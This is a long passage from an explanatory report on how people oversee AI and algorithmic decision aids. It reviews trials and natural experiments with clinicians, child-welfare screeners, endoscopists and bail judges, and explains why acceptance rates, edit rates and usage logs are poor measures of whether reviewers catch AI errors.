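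Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000 warnings, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Of the other 716 responses, at least 521 were to warnings that clinicians had ignored or only partly followed, because they fully followed only 195. Under-reliance was therefore the more common problem in this trial. However, the panel had more time than a clinician who may see five or six patients an hour, and the clinician may have known things about the patient that were not in the notes.

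The trial provides much less evidence about over-reliance, because only 42 warnings were bad. If clinicians had rejected half of them, the confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 35% to 65%. The earlier safety study of an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics included more bad advice. Its figures imply a catch rate of about 42%, so clinicians can evidently ignore a lot of good advice and still accept bad advice.

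Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the adviser and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the adviser, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures is misleading because the raw rate was slightly higher with the adviser. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. For example, at one clinic 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the adviser and 401 saw one without it.

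Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Bad outcomes are so rare in primary care that even a large trial may be too small to show whether better responses to warnings help patients. Expert review of individual warnings needs far fewer cases, but its findings depend on the experts being right.

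### Assigning cases, clinicians or clinics

The unit of randomization is whatever researchers randomly assign to AI or no AI. They assigned cases in the Dane County trial, developers' tasks in the METR trial, and clinicians in the Penda trial. Researchers could also assign whole clinics or courts.

Randomizing larger units reduces statistical power, and METR's proposal to randomize by developer would have the same drawback. The table applies the same variance formula, 1 + (m − 1)·ρ, to a hypothetical trial with 10,000 cases, 100 clinicians and ten clinics.

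| Unit | Cases per unit (m) | Assumed correlation within a unit (ρ) | Variance factor | Equivalent independent cases | Main route for leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 1 | none | 1 | 10,000 | The same person works with and without AI |
| Clinician | 100 | 0.01 | 2.0 | about 5,000 | Colleagues talk and share patients |
| Clinic | 1,000 | 0.005 | 6.0 | about 1,700 | Staff move between clinics |

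Even a small correlation can substantially increase the sample size a trial needs when each unit contains many cases. The sample size calculation for the second Penda trial used a factor of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.006. Randomizing just ten clinics also carries a real risk that the busiest or best-run ones end up in the same group by chance.

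Randomly assigning cases gives the most statistical power but also the most direct route for leakage, the spread of habits from the AI group to the group without AI. A judge who sees the score in half of all cases may learn which parts of a criminal record raise it, then apply that knowledge when the score is hidden. This makes the two groups of decisions more alike, so the trial underestimates the score's influence. Imai and colleagues tested for effects of earlier cases on later ones and found none. But Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the test may have been too weak to detect them.

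Agweyu and colleagues assigned clinicians because they thought a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the adviser. This didn't fully separate the groups. In the first Penda study, one clinician wrote that better notes among users had a "ripple effect" on those without the adviser. In the second, 306 patients saw clinicians from both groups, and a software error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the adviser. The habits may not have spread far, since the share of visits left in red stayed at about 40% among clinicians without access in the first study.

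A larger sample can't remove the bias from leakage. If clinicians without AI pick up 30% of its benefit from their colleagues, the trial will measure 70% of the true effect. It will need about twice as many cases to detect that smaller effect, since 1/0.7² is about 2. Assigning AI by clinician rather than by case can therefore be worth the loss of power if it prevents enough leakage. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites when clinicians strongly influence one another or compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds.

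### Effects that change with repeated exposure

People may respond differently to an AI's hundredth recommendation than to its first. They may come to accept its advice without thinking, grow tired of false alarms, or learn which recommendations to trust. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

They separate several effects that a single average would mix together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four groups of clinicians have these error rates in the twelfth week of a trial:

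| History of AI use (invented) | Error rate in week 12 |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 20% |
| Got AI for the first time in week 12 | 14% |
| Had AI from week 1 | 17% |
| Had AI from week 1 and lost it in week 12 | 23% |

The immediate effect of AI is a six-point drop in the error rate, from 20% to 14%. The habituation effect of using it for 12 weeks is a three-point rise, from 14% to 17%. The global effect is the sum of the two, a three-point drop, which is what an organization would get in week 12 if everyone had used AI from the start. The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it. Here it is a three-point rise, which suggests that the clinicians' own skills have declined.

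A trial that assigns cases could overstate the benefit here. Each clinician would have seen advice on about half of their earlier cases. If half the exposure causes half the habituation and half the loss of skill, the error rate in week 12 would be 15.5% with advice and 21.5% without it. The trial would show a six-point reduction in errors, twice the benefit of giving everyone AI.

The bias can also go the other way. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become more likely to agree with the AI the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. Their accuracy rises by 16 points, because most of the recommendations they newly accept are correct, but their catch rate falls by 20 points. A long trial that shows advice on a random half of cases would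 detect only about half of the gain in accuracy and half of the damage to oversight. If the researchers measured only accuracy, they would not see the damage.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that randomly assigns some people to have AI throughout the trial and others never to have it, while the rest gain or lose access at staggered times. This lets researchers estimate each effect separately, but it needs many participants. In simulations of growing over-reliance, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomly assigning cases did, even when earlier exposure had a strong influence, and more than 3,600 when that influence was weak. Both numbers are larger than the roughly 100 clinicians at Penda.

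The first Penda study found some evidence of learning. The share of visits in which the adviser's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Clinicians may have become better at avoiding mistakes, or better at writing notes that satisfied the adviser. Taking the adviser away from some clinicians and having experts assess the patients directly would have helped distinguish these explanations.

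Earlier exposure may also have affected the second Penda trial, which began four days after the first study ended. Some of the clinicians assigned to work without the adviser had probably been using it until recently. The trial would underestimate the adviser's benefit compared with never having had it if these clinicians had kept good habits from using it, and overestimate that benefit if they had come to depend on it.

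## System faults, rollouts and overrides studied after the fact

No child protection agency would deliberately show its staff wrong risk scores to see who noticed. So researchers sometimes study such situations through natural experiments, which are events that nobody planned as experiments but that change what people see, or who makes a decision, for reasons largely unrelated to the individual cases. A software fault, the rollout of a new tool and a court's duty rota have each given researchers a chance to study oversight this way.

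### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Call screeners at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of suspected abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home and whether the child will be reported again. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

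A fault discovered some time after the launch had caused database queries to return zero for some of the model's inputs, so the model could score a family with a long record as if it had none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low and others were too high.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score each case should have had and compared it with what the screeners decided. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, which left 11,802 in which the screener had a real choice.

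When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the score was too low, and around 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have treated cases with the same displayed score alike. The investigations supported the screeners' choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

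Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones. If we treat the recalculated score as correct, these are the catch rate and the false override rate for this label. Below the top range of scores, screeners treated cases with inflated scores much like cases with correct ones.

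The main alternative explanation is that the screeners never noticed anything wrong with the scores. They heard the call, which was not an input to the model, and they could search the county's records, which still contained the correct history. A screener who relied on these sources and never looked at the score would also investigate more of the underestimated cases.

The screeners didn't ignore the tool altogether. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. But among these cases, the rate was about the same however low the displayed score was. If the displayed score had caused the increase, we would expect a smaller increase where the score was too low. Perhaps the tool's arrival made screeners study the records more closely. The affected families may also have been unusual,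 because a fault that turns inputs into zeros can only change the scores of families with something on record.

A screener's independent judgment protects a child even if the screener doesn't realize that the score is wrong, but it doesn't help anyone repair the system. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score. They add that the display might have made things worse by persuading screeners to stop checking the original records.

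People may also accept some kinds of error more readily than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of Maryland courts, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offenses they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly low.

In Allegheny County, introducing the tool had no clear effect on the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children. Later child welfare research suggests that workers' overrides may reduce racial disparities compared with following an algorithm.

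All of these results come from screeners who had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired later would do as well, since they might never learn to interpret the raw records themselves.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Unaided skill matters to oversight because some AI errors are not visible in the output. During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, detection software marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The doctor can look closely at a false marker and dismiss it. A polyp the software misses has no marker, so the doctor will catch the error only by finding the polyp without help. If doctors lose that skill, they will catch fewer of the polyps the software misses, and an employer may not notice while the software is working well.

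In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish centers that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centers were taking part in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the rollout and the three months after it, leaving out each center's first 100 examinations after the rollout. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

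The outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

| | Before rollout, no AI | After rollout, AI off | After rollout, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

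Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection of the most dangerous growths does not seem to have fallen. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods and slightly more cancers in the second, but advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare for a precise comparison.

If the fall is real, it also changes how we should read randomized trials of the software. Within the second period, AI appears to raise detection, from 22.4% of examinations without it to 25.3% with it. But before doctors had AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already weakened the doctors' unaided work. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design tries to isolate this skilling effect.

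### Patients, workload and staff

A before-and-after comparison attributes to AI everything that changed between the two periods. One thing that can change is the case mix, meaning the kinds of patient who come in. With two age groups, the overall detection rate is

overall rate = share of older patients × their rate + share of younger patients × their rate

The overall rate can therefore fall even if doctors detect adenomas just as well in each group. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to explain a six-point fall, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, so the actual drop was probably much smaller. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection slightly, because men have more adenomas. After the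 researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

That adjustment can't account for unrecorded differences. An obvious source of these was Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the centers had seen sooner. The researchers could not check this properly because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

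The doctors may also have worked faster, and hurried examinations could produce the same fall in detection as a loss of skill. Their total workload may not have doubled, because screening had stopped, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, which was also below the rate before the rollout, though that difference could be due to chance. The rate would fall if the new patients had fewer adenomas. It might also fall if the doctors had become less attentive, since they have to point the camera at a polyp before the software can mark it. The data don't show which explanation is right.

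Changes in staff are less of a problem, because the researchers included only doctors who worked in both periods. But detection fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, and the figure for the men is compatible with no change. Detection also fell most at the centers with the highest initial rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary period.

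Time trends are the other main weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists them alongside case mix and seasonal variation as possible explanations. With a comparison group of similar centers that did not introduce AI, researchers could have subtracted the change at those centers from the change at the centers with AI, removing any trend that affected both equally.

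### Letters, a reply and a Norwegian trial

In a critical letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the fall may reflect doctors reallocating their skills. If software reliably finds polyps, doctors might spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills people need when the AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the software switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

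In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on, as if they were waiting for markers. This would weaken oversight even if the doctors' skills were intact.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study hypothesis-generating and say better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

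Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) also addressed the question in a trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

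| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group clearly lost skill. As a group, the less experienced doctors appeared to keep more than half of their improvement, almost entirely because the share of examinations each doctor did had changed. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and those who did the most already had above-average rates of finding polyps at the start. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher than before AI, with an interval from 21% lower to 34% higher.

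The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall of about five percentage points. The software had not noticeably helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. The outcome also excluded polyps under 5 mm, where a loss of skill might show up first. The trial was another before-and-after comparison, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order.

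A larger study from Japan, Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline. It followed 53 doctors for three years at one hospital, which had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors with high initial detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, and the others did not get worse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, welcomes the result but notes that some of the researchers had developed the software.

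Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found significantly more invasive cancers without AI. They suggest that AI markers on trivial growths may distract doctors from more serious ones. If so, AI could make doctors less likely to catch the most serious growths it misses, even if their skills have not declined. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that the two groups of patients may have differed in unmeasured ways. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so it would be surprising if a few markers had made doctors overlook many of them.

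### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

The studies of hotline screeners and doctors compare groups of cases that may have differed from the start. A study of judges can avoid much of this problem if the court assigns cases largely at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. The judge received the score and a report that included information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges. The 62 judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release, 54% of recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

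The court runs day and night, and judges work in rotating shifts, so a defendant's judge depends largely on when the arrest happened. Among people arrested at similar times, the researchers found no sign that some judges received riskier defendants than others, so differences in results between judges should reflect the judges themselves.

Judges also differ in how strict they are. One who releases only the safest half of defendants will see little misconduct, which here means missing a court date or being arrested again. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the comparison was with the 80% who had the lowest risk scores:

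effect of overrides = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among the same share with the lowest scores

If the result is positive, the judge did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

The last term has the same selective labels problem as the Dane County trial, because judges detained some of the people with low scores. But some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their defendants resembled other judges' defendants because assignment was close to random. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against their release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs. Without the near-random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

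An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points), and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though the standard error is 14 points.

The estimates imply that experienced judges did worse than chance at choosing whom to detain. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean the judges detained people who were safer than those they let go. This conclusion depends heavily on the extended line used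 to estimate the 14.7%. If the true figure for everyone were 16.7%, two standard errors higher, the rate among detained defendants would have been about 21% if released, and the judges would have been detaining riskier people.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the outcomes most favorable to the judges beyond that point.

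### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones, so Angelova and colleagues compared the other judges with a group that very probably did worse than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. Like the careful and random reviewers, they would look the same on a dashboard.

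The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to warnings that did predict it, such as a note from court staff that the defendant might be a danger to others. In a survey, they placed much more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasized mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

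The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After they dealt with a person arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, even though the case gave them no information about the next defendants. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases.

Experience, political affiliation and a background as a prosecutor did not distinguish the groups. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

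The judges might have looked unskilled only because they were pursuing other goals. A judge who cares mostly about violent crime might accept more missed court dates, and would score badly on a measure that counts both equally. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for each kind of misconduct separately, and again with each kind weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, and in the weighted version 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

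Release conditions are a more serious difficulty. The better judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and nine points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions. If these measures prevent misconduct, some judges may have achieved better results through the conditions they set rather than by choosing well whom to release. That would still be a useful human contribution, but it would not show that these judges were better at spotting the algorithm's errors.

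The study measures the net effect of all of a judge's overrides, so it doesn't separate the catch rate from the false override rate. It also can't show whether the algorithm improved the judges' decisions, because every judge saw its recommendations. The recommendations clearly had some influence, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used another natural experiment, in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because a recommendation makes a decision easier for the judge to defend.

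Outside pressure can change how often judges override algorithmic recommendations without making them better at it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

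### Real stakes and weaker claims about cause

Natural experiments capture behavior that is hard to reproduce in a planned study. The hotline screeners were deciding about real children and had no reason to suspect that anyone would later compare their decisions with corrected scores. The bail judges were also doing their ordinary work. People take extra care when they know a researcher is watching, and studying ordinary work after the fact removes most of that effect. The Polish and Norwegian doctors, however, knew they were working with AI as part of a trial.

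Researchers studying these events can't control what else changes at the same time. How much this weakens a causal claim depends on how the event determined which cases were affected. In the bail study, a duty rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the study supports a fairly strong claim that judges differ in skill. The Allegheny fault was further from random because it affected families with particular kinds of record. The Polish rollout coincided with a national change in who was having colonoscopies, so its result is best treated as a reason to run a better study.

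Researchers who study accidental faults also can't choose which ones they get. A fault that staff notice right away gets fixed before it produces much data, so the faults that last long enough to study are likely to be ones people are bad at noticing. Organizations may also keep faults secret, and De-Arteaga and colleagues praise Allegheny County for disclosing this one. Researchers can avoid both problems by inserting faults deliberately where this is safe.

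Organizations can make future accidents more informative with little effort. If they store each output exactly as the user saw it, along with the inputs behind it, researchers can later work out which outputs were wrong. Organizations can also introduce a tool at different sites in a random order, so that researchers can use the sites still waiting for it to identify trends unrelated to AI. The Polish centers all started within three weeks of one another, which left almost no time for such a comparison.

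## Acceptance rates, edit rates and review times in usage logs

Few organizations get a natural experiment, but many already have usage logs, also called telemetry, which automatically record what users of a product accept, edit, reject or interrupt. These logs describe real work and can cover millions of decisions at almost no cost, though they rarely include whether the AI was right.

### What the software records

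A code-completion tool proposes the next few words or lines while a programmer types. The programmer either presses a key to insert the suggestion or keeps typing, and the software logs the choice. The acceptance rate is the share of AI suggestions that the user approves.

Even a simple acceptance rate needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a coding model on users' choices, describes a plugin that reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab. The plugin reports a rejection if the user edits something else or ten seconds pass without a Tab. If a programmer reads a long suggestion for 12 seconds before deciding, the plugin may already have reported a rejection.

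Some products also measure retention, the share of accepted text that is still in the file after a set time, such as a day or a month. If a programmer accepts a suggestion and deletes it a minute later, it still counts toward the acceptance rate but not as retained text. Retention can therefore reflect errors that people found after accepting a suggestion. But retained code can contain bugs that nobody noticed, and people also delete good code when their plans change.

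When AI drafts a letter or a medical note, the software can store the draft, the final version, and how long the person took before clicking "send". Coding agents also log how users answer their requests for permission to act.

### Edit rates and a wrong dose

The edit rate measures how much of an AI's text people change. One common version is

edit rate = character changes / characters in the draft

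Character changes are the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. Suppose an AI drafts the sentence "Take 50 mg daily." for a patient who should take 10 mg. The sentence has 17 characters, including spaces and the full stop. A doctor who corrects the dose changes one of them, so the edit rate is 1/17, or about 6%. Another doctor misses the mistake but adds "Please" to the start. That takes seven insertions, counting the space, and one substitution, "t" for "T", so the edit rate is 8/17, or about 47%.

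The contrast is greater in a full message. In a 400-character reply, correcting the dose changes one character, which gives an edit rate of 0.25%. Rewriting the closing paragraph might change 120 characters, which gives a rate of 30% but leaves the dose at five times the right amount.

Many edits to AI drafts have little to do with errors. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes with a draft from GPT-4o. Of the 142 changes to the drafts that the researchers classified, only 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous content, such as a statement that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye. Another 63 removed unnecessary detail, 43 added something missing or specific to the patient's situation, and nine improved the wording. Some of the additions may have repaired dangerous omissions, but a character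 count can't distinguish these from a friendly remark about the local clinic.

The surgeons also left in advice they disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". When surgeons could type directly into the drafts, they edited only 34 of 144.

A low edit rate can occur even when people check every draft. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of AI-drafted reports but reported no significant time savings, because they remained responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes a related criticism, that similarity scores for AI-written visit notes summarize a whole note without identifying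 what the clinician changed.

### Two ways to reach 97% acceptance

Suppose staff accept 90% of an AI system's outputs one year and 97% the next. The system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. The table shows both possibilities for 1,000 outputs, assuming that staff never reject a correct one.

| Per 1,000 outputs (invented) | First year | Second year, better AI | Second year, weaker checking |
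|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Errors that staff reject | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Outputs accepted | 900 | 970 | 970 |
| Errors accepted | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 100% | 30% |

The acceptance rate, which is one minus the override rate, can rise from 90% to 97% for two different reasons. The AI's error rate may fall from 10% to 3% while staff still catch every error, or the error rate may stay at 10% while the share of errors that staff catch falls from 100% to 30%.

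The two causes can also occur together if people check less closely as the AI improves. The acceptance rate would then go up whether more or fewer errors get through.

### Auditing a random sample

Independent experts can audit a random sample of the outputs that staff accepted. This would take a few days of expert time and show whether the AI had improved or checking had weakened, which even a year of acceptance data could not show. With the better AI in the table, a sample of 200 accepted outputs would contain no errors. With weaker checking, 70 of the 970 accepted outputs are wrong, so the same sample would contain about 14 errors.

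The sample has to be random because the obvious alternatives are biased. Complaints reveal only the errors that someone noticed, and staff who choose cases for audit may choose the ones they remember checking.

Auditing accepted outputs gives the share of them that are wrong, but not the catch rate. For that, the auditors also need a sample of rejected outputs. Let a be the acceptance rate, u the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and w the share of rejected outputs that are wrong. Then

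catch rate = (1 − a)·w / [(1 − a)·w + a·u]

With weaker checking, reviewers accept 97% of outputs, and 7.2% of the accepted outputs and all of the rejected ones are wrong, so the reviewers catch 30% of the errors. Mixing the accepted and rejected samples also keeps auditors from simply deferring to the reviewer, because they don't know what the reviewer decided. When people edit drafts instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditors can compare each draft with the final version and count how many of the draft's errors were removed.

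Detecting rare errors takes larger samples. If one accepted output in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing no errors. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n outputs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/n, or 1.5% for a sample of 200. An organization worried about rare but disastrous errors could sample its riskiest outputs more heavily, then weight the results to estimate the overall rate. Auditors also make mistakes, and they will miss the same errors as the reviewers if those errors are hard for any expert to see.

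### Code completion

GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used code-completion tools, made the acceptance rate a popular measure of success. *The Golden Metrics*, an undated post by its competitor Devin, gives only one figure for Copilot's early rate, 30%. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) reported that a new model and better filtering had raised acceptance by a relative 6%, which would take a 30% rate to about 32%. GitHub presented the increase as a productivity gain and did not claim that it measured how well programmers checked the code.

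GitHub has since become warier of acceptance rate as a measure. In *The road to better completions* (October 2025), it reported a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters", but warned that optimizing for acceptance alone favors short, simple suggestions. For example, a tool can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting closing brackets, which few people would reject.

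A tool can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a 2025 model for the code editor Cursor that made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. Over the same amount of typing, the new model would make 790 suggestions and programmers would accept 38.4% of them, or 303. The number accepted would barely change, but an analyst who saw only the rate might conclude that programmers had become less critical.

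Filtering probably helps programmers waste less time on bad suggestions. But a model trained on acceptances learns what people accept, including errors they fail to notice. This training discourages obvious mistakes more than subtle ones, so the errors that remain may be harder to catch.

Devin's post proposes counting the accepted characters of AI code per opportunity to make a suggestion, and claims that vendors can't game this figure. The measure does give low scores to tools that rarely make suggestions or offer only trivial code. But it is no better than the acceptance rate for measuring oversight, because a programmer who accepts everything without reading it would produce a high score.

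The amount of AI code that developers kept was a weak signal of their reliance on AI in at least one experiment. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools under time pressure. By the study's measure, the AI code that developers kept made up 15% of their work in the one-hour group and 5% in the four-hour group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

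The researchers had more success with their own measure, the offloading score. A language model estimates how many steps the person would have needed without AI, and the score is the share of those steps that the AI saved. Someone who took six steps for a job that would otherwise have taken ten scores 0.4. The average was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four, a significant difference. But retention nearly tripled, and each group had only 20 people, so this is thin evidence that the offloading score is the better measure. Developers with higher scores also tended to understand their finished code less well, apart from a group who had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks. Poor understanding would make it harder to find errors, although the experiment did not test this.

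### AI-drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors through an online portal. The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and can start from it or from a blank page. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three American health systems where clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. At a large New York health system, clinicians started from the draft in 19.4% of cases where the software displayed one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

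*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found a much higher rate at a Dutch university hospital, where clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. Some of the gap may come from what each study counted. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that the New York system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If a system writes 1,000 drafts and clinicians start 40 of their 200 replies from one, the use rate is 20% of replies or 4% of drafts. The Dutch study counted only replies, and only from clinicians who had completed a training course to get access.

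A reply that starts from an AI draft may also keep little of its text. In the Dutch hospital, only 227 of the 529 replies that began with a draft matched it by 10% or more on a measure of shared wording. So about a quarter of all 919 replies kept a meaningful amount of the AI's text. Use ranged from 21% of replies in oncology to 100% in orthopedics, which probably doesn't mainly reflect how carefully each department checks. The researchers suggest that generic instructions to the AI suited some specialties better than others.

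Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also report the percentage of "words adjusted", with a median of 18% for drafts that clinicians largely kept. The percentage is the difference in word count between the draft and the reply, divided by the draft's word count. A doctor who replaced every word with a different one would score zero, and so would one who corrected "twice a day" to "once a week". The researchers conclude that the adoption rate and the variation in edits imply safe use, but nobody checked whether the replies that patients received were correct.

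Clinicians in live systems rarely send a draft untouched. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need for edits before sending. In the system with 17.5% use, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If both figures refer to the same drafts, that is about 15% of the drafts they used. Frequent editing does not by itself show that doctors are reading closely and fixing what is wrong.

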